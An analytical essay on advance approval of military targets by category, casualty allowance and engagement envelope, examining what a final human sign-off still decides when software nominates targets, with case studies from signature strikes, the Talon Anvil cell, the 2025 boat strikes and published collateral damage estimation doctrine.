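# Approving Military Targets by Category in Advance: What the Final Human Sign-Off Still Decides

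## How a strike is approved, and what can be approved in advance

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. In large militaries, staff do this work in several stages, and near the end an officer approves the particular strike. This last human approval is the final sign-off. Commanders can also issue a category-level pre-approval, which is an order that authorises attacks on every target of a described kind before anyone knows of a particular one. For example, an order may allow subordinates to attack any enemy rocket launcher they find.

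Software now does part of the sorting. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the jobs that AI tools perform or assist with on the US military's Maven platform, including identifying and tracking people and objects, ranking possible courses of action and estimating collateral damage. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. If an order supplies the category and software supplies the match, the decisions left to the officer who signs depend on which decisions other people have already made.

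### A planned strike

Suppose analysts in a NATO operation suspect that an adversary is keeping rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes the steps from that suspicion to an attack.

Before anyone considers the warehouse as a target, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves "target sets" for the operation, which are broad groups such as air defence forces, missiles or the petroleum industry. It also authorises a level of collateral damage. The commander of the joint force then turns these decisions into guidance for the staff.

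Analysts then build a folder on the warehouse. They record its identity, location, function, significance and description, and assess what its loss would do to the adversary and how the adversary might compensate. Intelligence staff check this work for accuracy, and the warehouse joins a list of candidates. During validation, a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, considers whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law, and whether the sources are credible. The board may accept the warehouse as a target, with or without restrictions. If the warehouse turns out to be a protected site, it belongs on the no-strike list.

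Once a target is validated, an analyst or software must still nominate it, which means putting it forward for attack. Specialists match a weapon to the warehouse and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm, using a formal method that NATO borrows from the United States. The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets, which serves as a formal order to attack them.

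Before the attack, the force must positively identify the warehouse, which means being reasonably certain that this building, at this location, is a valid military objective. It should cancel or suspend the strike if the warehouse turns out not to be a military objective or if the expected civilian harm has become excessive. Afterwards, staff assess the damage and track civilian casualties.

The final sign-off on a planned strike comes after several earlier approvals and may not add much. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American counterpart to the NATO doctrine, says that for planned targets the last steps before an attack "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though they sometimes lead to a change or a cancellation. A quick signature is therefore not a problem in itself. It can be quick for the warehouse because a number of people have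 already examined the building.

### Law, rules of engagement and the power to order a strike

Both the earlier and the later approvals must satisfy three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons, methods and targets that limit harm to civilians.

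The main written source of targeting law is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but *On Target* (Schmitt and Widmar, 2014) notes that both accept nearly all of its targeting provisions as customary law, which binds them anyway. States still disagree about some details, including what to presume in cases of doubt.

Rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when and how its members may use force. They may be stricter than the law but not looser. A Just Security essay by former military practitioners explains that such rules can restrict the permissible targets, area, hours and munitions. They can also specify what evidence a strike requires. If nobody is observing the target directly, for example, the rules might require two kinds of verification, such as a phone intercept and earlier intelligence that an enemy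 meeting will take place in the building.

Engagement authority is the power to order a strike. A commander who holds it may delegate it if the orders permit, and the rank required usually depends on the type of target and the harm expected. If a strike exceeds what a lower rank may approve, the decision goes to a higher one, which is called escalation. In an example from Just Security, a targeting team might have to escalate a strike to a one-star commander if it estimates two civilian deaths. In a coalition, each government can also refuse to let its own forces take part in a given strike.

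Legal advisers support this process, ideally from the beginning, but the commander remains responsible. NATO also calls for formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, especially while staff develop the target and when the commander approves it. An inspector reviewing the decisions months later will depend heavily on those records.

### When there is no time

A launcher on a truck, unlike a warehouse, may be gone in a few minutes, so both doctrines use a shorter sequence for such targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. When a sensor detects a possible target, operators point other sensors at it to identify it and pin down its position, then keep it in view. Staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the collateral damage and choose a weapon, and someone with engagement authority approves the strike. An initial assessment of the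 result follows the strike.

These are largely the questions the staff asked about the warehouse, but fewer people answer them, in far less time. If the aircraft that spots the target can also attack it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff foresee "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

Military doctrine calls for answering as many of the questions as possible beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this the key to success against targets that need an immediate response. In NATO's sample table for this purpose, the entry for a truck carrying a loaded Scud missile ranks the truck above all planned targets, reserves engagement authority to the joint force commander, cites a rule of engagement and sets the authorised level of collateral damage. If the truck is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, the instruction is to engage it immediately with any available asset. Most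 of the decision to strike is therefore made before anyone sees a Scud, but somebody still has to establish that the truck on the screen is carrying one, and who or what is near it.

### Three forms of advance approval

The Scud entry combines a kind of target, a limit on harm and conditions for firing. Orders can approve each of these in advance, and each approval removes a different question that the signing officer would otherwise have to decide.

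Approval by category specifies which kinds of target a force may attack. It requires a membership test, meaning a rule and a standard of proof for deciding whether a person, object or radar track belongs to the category. NATO's target sets are a weak form of category approval, because they limit what staff may propose and NATO still requires a legal assessment before any engagement. By contrast, full pre-approval of a category authorises an attack on anything that passes the test.

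Under approval by casualty allowance, a given officer may approve a strike only if the expected number of civilian deaths is within a set limit, which US forces called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). NATO states that even within approved levels, the commander must decide for each target whether the harm would be excessive and must take all feasible precautions to avoid it, so the allowance is not a quota of lawful deaths.

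An engagement envelope is a set of limits on area, time, target type and weapon within which a unit or a weapon may use force without a further order. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, gives the example of the Harpy, a loitering munition that a crew can launch into a designated area without knowing where any target is. The Harpy circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decided beforehand that active hostile radars are military objectives, compiled the library and set the confidence that a match requires, but nobody approves the strike on the particular radar.

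### An invented order

The following order is fictitious. It contains all three forms.

> From 18:00 on 3 May until 18:00 on 6 May, duty officers of the rank of major or above may approve strikes on any rocket crew, launcher or rocket store of the northern militia between the river and Highway 4. A person or object qualifies if the targeting system reports a match of 80 per cent or higher. Strikes must use guided bombs of up to 250 kg. Duty officers may accept up to three expected civilian deaths per strike, and must refer any strike with a higher expected toll to the division commander.

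Now suppose that the system nominates a van parked at a farm, and a major has to sign.

| Matter | What the order settles | What remains for the major |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Rocket crews, launchers and stores qualify, and an 80 per cent match is sufficient proof | Whether this van really belongs to a rocket crew, and how old the information is |
| Civilian harm | The major may accept up to three expected deaths | Whether the estimate fits the farm as it is tonight, and whether those deaths would be excessive for this van |
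| Place, time and weapon | The area, the 72 hours, the type and maximum size of bomb | Whether waiting, or a smaller bomb, would spare people |
| Who decides | A major, or the division commander above three deaths | Whether to refuse, or to refer the case upward anyway |

The right-hand column involves a lot of work, none of which could have been done in advance through drafting. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object under attack. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

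The major may not do that work. Suppose that at ten past three in the morning, the screen shows a map, a match of 84 per cent, an estimate of two deaths and a queue of eleven more nominations. The major sees that 84 is above the threshold of 80 and that two is below the threshold of three, and signs. The log will correctly record that a major approved the strike, but the major has only compared two pairs of numbers. The software picked out this van using a test that other people built, and the major was unlikely to stop the strike unless a number had fallen on the wrong side of its threshold.

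Hidden delegation occurs when records show a human approving each strike, but whoever or whatever sorts cases into the approved categories has in effect made the choice.

With the same order and the same van, the major could instead have had a live picture, ten minutes and an analyst to question. The analyst might explain that the match rests mainly on a phone that was near a launch site two days earlier. The major might then refuse, wait for the van to leave the farm, or sign after all, and each of these would be a decision about this particular van. The two nights could still leave identical entries in the log, and an inspector could not tell them apart by reading the order.

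### Ordinary delegation, and the case for deciding early

Delegation is not improper in itself, and no army could fight without it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, includes it in a philosophy of command described as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. This is partly because an enemy may cut the links to headquarters, and crews then have to act on what they know of the commander's intent. NATO also wants engagement authority held at the lowest practical level and the operation plan to state who holds it.

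This kind of delegation is open. An order names the recipient and sets the limits, the recipient knows about the power, and a superior is accountable for delegating it. In the bad version of the major's night, the order names the major, but the software and the people who set its threshold effectively make the choice. Those people may not know they are exercising something like engagement authority, and no commander has considered whether they should. A machine can select targets without this concealment. A Harpy selects the radar it hits, but everyone concerned knows that it does, and no log lists an officer as having chosen it.

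The early decision may well be more careful than the late one. The people who draft a category order can take days over it, consult lawyers and analysts, and argue about the threshold, while the major has a few minutes and may be tired. According to an essay in Just Security, civilians are always at greatest risk when there is little time to deliberate, and it is easier to limit the harm from a planned attack than from one in the middle of a firefight. By the same account, many current procedures come from counter-insurgency and would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength, so a full staff process for every target may not be possible in a large war. Early decisions also protect people. A no-strike list is decided in advance, and few would want each duty officer to reconsider every night whether the hospitals should stay on it.

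This argument has a limit, though. Planned strikes are safer because staff spend time studying a known target, as they did with the warehouse. Staff preparing a category order can use that time to improve the category, the standard of proof and the ceiling on harm, but they can't learn anything about a van that nobody has seen yet, or about who is asleep in the farmhouse beside it.

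## Checking the category: who counts as a member, and on what proof

In the invented order, the van at the farm qualifies because the targeting system reports an 84 per cent match. The order does not define a rocket crew or specify what the system compares the van with. A reviewer should start with the two parts of the membership test, the rule for who counts as a member and the standard of proof.

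Either the definition of the category or the proof of membership can fail while the other is sound. An enemy fighter carrying a mortar to a firing position is a lawful target, but a grainy picture does not prove that a man is one if the object he is carrying could be a drainpipe. Analysts may also be quite certain that a man is about thirty and in a hostile village, but those facts are almost no help in deciding whether they may attack him.

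### A name and a description

When a commander approves an attack on a named person, somebody has already judged the evidence about that person, though staff still have to find the right individual. When a commander approves a description, nobody has yet judged the evidence about anyone, so whether the force may attack a given man stays undecided until somebody compares him with the description. In the American drone campaigns, an attack on a named person is called a personality strike. A signature strike targets unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern taken to show that they are fighters.

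Members of a category can also be identified by name. A 2026 analysis in Just Security describes how Israel has pursued people who took part in the attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli services apparently identify participants using captured video, facial recognition, intercepted communications and location data. The targets range from someone who drove a tractor through the border fence to successive heads of Hamas's armed wing. "Participant in the attack" is a broad category, but a reviewer could ask to see the evidence against the tractor driver, whereas there is no equivalent file on an unknown man in a convoy.

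Approving targets by name does not prevent mistakes, though. In September 2010, aircraft in the Afghan province of Takhar bombed a convoy that was supposed to be carrying Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor. The research blog Geographical Imaginations (2012) recounts an investigation by Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, who found that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's election agent, and nine campaign workers. Special forces had followed phones and mapped the contacts between them. One source told Clark that they "were targeting the telephones" rather than tracking names. The NATO-led force insisted that it had killed the right man. On Clark's account, the approval named one person, but the people carrying it out were applying a description, namely whoever had a particular phone.

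### Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

The United States began choosing targets by description on a large scale in early 2008. Until then, operators hunting militant leaders in Pakistan's tribal areas had to confirm a suspect's identity before attacking. President George W. Bush then let them strike targets such as a convoy that looked like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Micah Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes a Bush official on a further loosening of the rules that summer: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

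Before a signature strike, drones often filmed a group or a compound, sometimes for days, and analysts combined the video with other intelligence to build a "pattern of life". If the pattern matched an approved signature, the people observed became targets.

Barack Obama disliked the practice when he first learned of it. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whom Zenko quotes, a CIA deputy director told Obama that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity without necessarily knowing who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to conduct them in Yemen.

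By then, strikes on unidentified people may have been the norm. An article republished by Common Dreams (2013) gives an estimate that American drones killed 2,600 to 4,700 people over a decade, and cites anonymous reports that many or even most of the strikes were on unidentified people. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report about 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010, of whom only 8 per cent were leaders or organisers senior enough for their identities to have been known beforehand. This suggests that most of the killing depended on the membership test, though it does not mean that the other 92 per cent were civilians.

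In public, officials described a different programme. Attorney General Eric Holder spoke of "specific senior operational leaders", and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, spoke of high-level leaders who were planning attacks. When asked about signature strikes in April 2012, Obama's counterterrorism adviser John Brennan said he had been speaking about strikes against individuals who were involved. Zenko found no official who had acknowledged or defended signature strikes on the record. A later White House report on the legal framework for using force claimed that American policy exceeded the legally required safeguards in important respects, but outsiders could hardly check this without the list of signatures.

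Most of what is known about that list comes from anonymous officials. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected their remarks from 2008 to 2013. For Pakistan, the examples include a compound where unknown people were assembling a car bomb, possession of explosives, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, and large groups of armed men. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, mentioned armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". These descriptions might come from one careful document, from several, or from none.

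The reported rules for Yemen were stricter. Officials said strikes required clear signs that an al-Qaeda leader was present or that people were plotting against Americans, and that low-level fighters battling the Yemeni government were not supposed to be targets. Experts told ProPublica that some strikes appeared to have hit local militants anyway.

### Which signatures could be lawful

Kevin Jon Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, concluded that some of the reported signatures clearly complied with international law's principle of distinction, while others either violated it or required evidence that the United States was unlikely to have before the attack. Under the test he described in a lecture on the article, reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), a strike is lawful only if the behaviour, if it really occurred, would make a person a lawful target and there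 was enough evidence that this person was engaged in it.

Heller counted about 14 signatures and discussed several of them in the lecture:

| Reported signature | Heller's view |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful, but being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| A known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful, but a mainly civilian compound only while in military use |
| Men of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful |
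| "Consorting" with known militants | Never lawful |
| Armed men travelling by truck in areas under al-Qaeda control | Never lawful |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on the meaning: guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during hostilities would count, while recruitment, propaganda, financing, food or lodging would not |

In the lecture, Heller thus judges two signatures lawful, three unlawful and one doubtful. A comment from the think tank CNAS (2013) wrongly presents the two as the lawful ones out of 14 examined, but Heller did not go through all 14 in the lecture.

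"Facilitator," in the last row, sounds like it describes a fighter, but it can cover both the man who brings mortar rounds to a battle and the woman who cooks for him. An officer checking a nomination against that word will not notice the difference unless the order's drafters explain it.

Heller's second question may be harder to answer. International law has no agreed level of certainty for attacking an unknown person. Heller argued that analysts need to follow someone over time, using intercepted communications and human sources, to confirm that the person belongs to an armed group. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who seldom justify such an effort, and the most controversial strikes took place in regions where such sources were scarce.

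Watching for longer does not always help either. In 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles down a mountain road in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three hours. According to Geographical Imaginations, the crew mistook cylindrical objects for rifles, adolescents for "military-aged males" and prayer for a sign of the Taliban. Each new observation seemed to confirm the last. Helicopters then attacked, killing at least 23 people, and the crew realised only afterwards that they were civilians, including women and children. The strike supported ground troops in a war zone and was not part of the campaign in Pakistan, but the crew inferred membership from behaviour in the same way.

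### Why an army need not know names

It can still be lawful to attack someone whose identity is unknown. Soldiers in a conventional war rarely know who they are shooting at. They may attack members of the opposing forces because of their status, even if they are asleep or walking to breakfast, unless they have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight. Steven Groves (2013) defended the American campaign in *Drone Strikes*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, where he argued that lethal force may lawfully be used against an enemy belligerent during an armed conflict.

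The argument has weight against groups that wear no uniform. A uniform is itself a very reliable signature. When fighters don't wear one, their opponents have to identify them by what they carry, where they train and whom they obey. A rule that required knowing a target's name would protect every foot soldier who stayed anonymous. Heller himself accepted that some unnamed people are lawful targets. Officials told reporters that the CIA watched people until their actions over time had made the threat obvious. According to Opinio Juris, one official claimed in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had. If so, strikes based on patterns did kill some of the people on the lists, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many strikes it took and who else died in them.

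A person's status as a member of a group can justify an attack only where there is an armed conflict with that group. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs the use of force, and Heller concluded that most of the signature strikes permitted by the law of war would violate human rights law. The attacker also needs evidence of membership. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept (2015) that people are presumed to be civilians in cases of doubt, and that the United States was "turning the exception into the rule" by presuming that the unidentified people it had killed were taking part in hostilities.

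Her complaint concerned how officials classified the dead. The New York Times had reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Such a rule ruins the feedback needed to check a membership test. If a strike kills four farmers and the record lists four militants, the test appears to have worked, and nobody can calculate how often it goes wrong. The rule does not, however, prove that operators fired at any man they saw.

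### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

People can stretch a category without help from software. Between 2014 and 2019, a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil, at times with fewer than 20 members, chose targets in the war against the Islamic State. Stars and Stripes (2021), summarising a December 2021 New York Times investigation, reports that the senior person on a shift was often a Delta Force sergeant or other non-commissioned officer.

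Before an ordinary strike, the cell had to watch the target for a set time, look for civilians and find evidence of enemy activity. An officer with engagement authority, sometimes with a lawyer beside them, then decided. Troops in imminent danger could skip all of this and call for aircraft directly. Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, said on the radio programme Fresh Air (*Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*) that the officer in charge answered "no" or "wait" more often than the cell liked, and that its members began to label the vast majority of their strikes as self-defence.

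Self-defence was a category of situation with its own membership test. Under the rules, a strike could qualify on the basis of either enemy fire or "hostile intent" towards American troops or their allies. According to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), a car driving miles from friendly forces could in some cases count as showing hostile intent. By late 2018, about 80 per cent of the airstrikes called in by Task Force 9, the larger special operations unit behind the cell, were labelled self-defence, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines.

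That figure is easy to confuse with one Philipps gave on Fresh Air, where he said that Talon Anvil launched "something like 80% or 90%" of the strikes. His Fresh Air figure is Talon Anvil's share of the air campaign, not the share it called self-defence. The 80 per cent also does not measure abuse, since some of those strikes will have protected local allies who really were under attack.

The label given to a strike can also affect how it is recorded afterwards. On 18 March 2019, American jets bombed a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz. The strike log classified the attack as self-defence. The officer who ordered it had seen no civilians on a standard-definition video feed. Analysts in Qatar, watching a sharper feed from another drone, saw women and children and two or three armed men who did not appear to be fighting. An Air Force lawyer raised concerns that the unit had added details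 to the log to justify the self-defence label.

US Central Command maintained that the strike was legitimate self-defence in response to an attack on allied Syrian forces. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, records that the command counted 16 of the 80 people killed as fighters and four as civilians. The command could not say whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Human Rights Watch (2022) criticised the Pentagon's later review for, among other things, "an overly elastic definition of combatants".

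Several senior special operations officers denied any widespread carelessness. A former member of the task force said the Pentagon's inspector general had examined about ten disputed incidents and found every strike legal. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who studied civilian casualties, found that the civilian casualty rate in Syria was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan and rose every year the cell operated. His comparison cannot show how much of this the self-defence label caused. For years, however, the people who wanted to carry out a strike chose the label themselves, and it moved the strike from a demanding procedure to a much lighter one.

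### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs, and later extended the campaign to the Pacific. The government said the first strike killed 11 members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. It called the people it was attacking "unlawful combatants" in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and told the United Nations it was acting in self-defence.

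The public account of the boat strikes did not make clear what the military had to know about the people aboard. A Justice Department opinion named 24 groups, but Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign*, a list of questions for Congress from late 2025, asks what makes someone a member of one, what an "affiliate" is, and whether a man who carries a gang's drugs for pay belongs to it. It also asks how sure analysts had to be and how many forms of identification they needed. It was also unclear whether the target was the people, the boat, the drugs or some combination.

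It was also unclear who approved the strikes. Some official posts credited Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with the order and others President Donald Trump; Just Security's examples for 10 November include both. The list includes questions about who held engagement authority and whether that person could delegate it or had done so.

A senior official told the Washington Post that a restricted group of four career lawyers and four political appointees had unanimously found the strikes legally available. Among supporters, Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, said that traffickers intend harm because they want to create addicts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that others proposed treating cocaine and fentanyl as chemical weapons. Just Security denies that any armed conflict with these groups exists, and the legal experts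 in Defense One's *Legal experts fail to see justification for continued U.S. military strikes* (2025) were also unpersuaded. If the critics are right, better intelligence about who was aboard would not resolve the legal problem, because proof that a man is a smuggler does not make him a combatant.

The first attack also raised the question of when someone stops being a target. Two men survived and climbed onto the overturned hull. The Intercept (2025) reports that they drifted for some 45 minutes while Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, asked his legal adviser whether the military could attack again. A further strike killed them. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Hegseth and the White House stressed that this had been Bradley's decision. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who take no further part in hostilities, so the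 dispute was about what the men were doing. Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike* reports that US personnel believed the men might have been calling for help, and perhaps for reinforcements. As with "hostile intent" in Syria, a broad reading of "hostilities" could allow the military to treat an ambiguous act as a reason to fire.

Two men survived a strike on 16 October. The Navy held them on a warship and two days later transferred them to Colombia and Ecuador. The United States could have questioned them about whether they belonged to any of the 24 groups, and Just Security asks why it did not detain them. Letting them go fits poorly with the claim that they were enemy combatants, though there may have been practical reasons for it.

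### What to ask about any category

The reviewer should ask for the text of the category's definition and the names of those who wrote and approved it, including whoever turned the words into indicators. A legal opinion that lists groups does not settle who belongs to them. In the invented order, a commander authorised strikes on rocket crews, but an engineer or analyst may have decided that a phone near a launch site counts towards a match.

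As in Heller's two questions, the rule for who counts as a member is separate from the evidence needed to show that someone meets it. For the van, a reviewer would want to know which observations produced the 84 per cent score, how old they are, and whether they come from independent sources or all from one phone. A score can be read as the probability that someone is a fighter only if somebody has checked it against known cases. The same applies to software such as Israel's Lavender, which scored people in Gaza.

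An order should list the facts that rule out a target that otherwise fits the category, such as surrender, shipwreck or the presence of a child, and say who must look for them. Exclusions that aren't written down can easily be dropped. In 2002, as Zenko recounts, a CIA drone killed an al-Qaeda planner and five other people in a car in Yemen. An official said afterwards that there would have been no strike if the women in the group had not travelled separately. One senator on the intelligence committee later wondered what would happen if the women got into the car next time. Missing evidence should also count against a match. In 2017, Talon Anvil bombed a supposed command centre in the Syrian village of Karama, although sensors had picked up no movement and no enemy radios or phones, and the drone team wanted to wait. The building was sheltering civilians, and the team counted more than two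 dozen people dead or seriously injured.

Adding a group to a category, lowering a threshold or reading "hostile intent" more broadly can admit as many new targets as a new order would, so it should need approval at the same rank. Reviewers can look for informal widening of a category by counting the strikes reported under each label each month. If a unit usually works behind the lines but reports 80 per cent of its strikes as self-defence, it should be asked to explain why.

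When a category has an expiry date, somebody has to renew it, and a reviewer can ask what the most recent strikes hit. The invented order ends after 72 hours. The looser rules of 2008 outlasted the president who approved them, and his successor extended the practice to another country. Some categories should lapse sooner than others because the behaviour that defines them can come to mean something else. Armed men in pickup trucks may be militants in March, but by June men who look the same may be villagers who have armed themselves against the militants.

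## Checking the casualty allowance: how many civilian deaths are accepted beforehand

If the van at the farm passes the membership test, the major still has to consider the people near it. Somebody set the casualty allowance of three expected deaths before the van turned up, and the estimate of two on the major's screen was made that night. A reviewer has to check both numbers, because the allowance limits only the forecast deaths, and the strike could kill more people than forecast.

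### How analysts form the estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon has released, sets out a version of the American method with five levels. At each of the first four, an analyst looks up a danger radius and checks for civilians or civilian objects within that distance of the target. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the analyst goes on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the radius smaller.

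| Level | What it adds | Weapons allowed if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that staff have identified the target, that the rules of engagement permit an attack and whether civilians also use the site; searches the widest area | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Assumes a guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Assumes a particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That warhead, or a guided one with a smaller radius |
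| 4 | Considers how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast | Usually a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target |
| 5 | Estimates the number of casualties | Depends on the casualty allowance |

A low estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius is the distance at which an unprotected person in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the analyst assumes civilians are indoors and the main danger to them is a collapsing building.

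Targets reach level 5 when the earlier levels cannot clear them. Some go there regardless, for example if civilians also use the building or if the enemy is holding people there as human shields. For each affected building, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate entries for houses, schools, hospitals and so on, by day, by night and during special events. If staff have better information from watching the place, they should use that instead. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. The analyst adds up the results, adds any human shields and rounds up.

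Suppose the farmhouse beside the van measures 50 feet by 40 and has two floors, for a total of 4,000 square feet, and half of that area is within the danger radius. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the calculation assumes eight people in the affected half, although no one has looked inside the house. Only the outer half of the radius reaches the house, so the factor is 0.25 and the estimate is two deaths. If the van were a few yards closer, the factor would be 1 and the estimate at least eight, and the major would have to refer the strike to the division commander.

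### How the number decides who signs

Under the 2015 method, the analyst compared the total with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value in the rules of engagement. The Secretary of Defense or the President could set this value, and if neither had, the regional commander could. If the total was at or below the value, the rating was "low". If the total was above it at every hour, the rating was "high", and the strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated that power.

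An officer who sees "low" on a screen could easily misread it. A strike with ten expected casualties is rated low if the cut-off is 10 and high if it is zero. An inspector who learns that 95 per cent of strikes were rated low therefore cannot tell how much harm was expected without knowing the cut-off in force at the time.

Comparing the estimated civilian deaths with the allowance can protect people without anyone refusing a strike. If the estimate for a building exceeds the allowance at night but not during the day, the analyst marks the target "Day attack only". Staff can also move the aim point or choose a smaller bomb.

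Reviewers should check whether the allowance counts only deaths or also injuries. The formula estimates casualties, which former practitioners writing in Just Security describe as civilians who may be injured or killed, but press reports about the limits often mention only deaths. An allowance of ten deaths permits more harm than an allowance of ten deaths and injuries combined.

The method also has limited power to stop an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it should not be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target. It also does not restrict strikes made in self-defence, and Talon Anvil came to label most of its strikes in Syria that way.

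### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". The estimate leaves out passing cars, people walking down the street and anyone else whose presence staff cannot reasonably predict. It assumes that weapons work as designed, and it excludes secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition or fuel. So if the van is full of rockets, the estimate of two does not include anyone the exploding rockets might kill.

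Some attacks, including those with aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, need no estimate of this kind. For hurried strikes, an air controller or aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode. If the only imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

Misidentifying the target may matter more than any of these exclusions. According to a footnote in the instruction, which cites feedback from operations, it causes most incidents of collateral damage. The formula counts only the people around a target, so if the van belongs to a family, the estimate leaves out the people inside it. An error in the membership test therefore makes the casualty estimate wrong too, even if the analyst has measured the farmhouse carefully.

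An officer can approve a strike without knowing that civilians are present, as happened in Mosul on 17 March 2017. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, an American aircraft bombed a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb set off explosives planted by the Islamic State, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Brigadier General John Richardson, who held engagement authority, did not know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused the strike if he had known. Accounts conflict over whether earlier information had pointed to a high risk. A lower casualty allowance could have stopped this strike only if someone had first learned that there were civilians in the building.

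### Mullah Omar and the first limits

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the numerical limits grew out of a missed chance to strike. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, he headed a cell operating Predator drones. His team watched a man they had identified as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to his car in Kandahar. A lawyer at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the team lost him.

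Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten explained how they would have helped: "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." The lawyers could then be told to stand down. This is one man's recollection two decades later, and he disapproved of the result because he thought commanders should judge each case. But if he is right, one early purpose of the limit was to settle arguments about particular strikes.

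### Thirty expected deaths in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders reportedly needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They reportedly proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

Both figures come from an assessment by the chief allied air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn relayed them from a New York Times report, Gordon's *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (2003). Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* gives the same threshold as a reported figure, and Gersten also recalled a limit of 30.

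Moseley's figure alone does not show whether Rumsfeld's approval was a real check. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that staff had briefed a list of only 24 to 28 targets with high estimates up to President George W. Bush. The force hit 20 of them. The official said that planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points, thrown out many and reduced the expected harm at many others. This account may be compatible with Moseley's, since one target can take several strikes and the list may have covered only targets planned before the war. If staff had already removed the worst proposals, Rumsfeld's approval of the rest would not be surprising.

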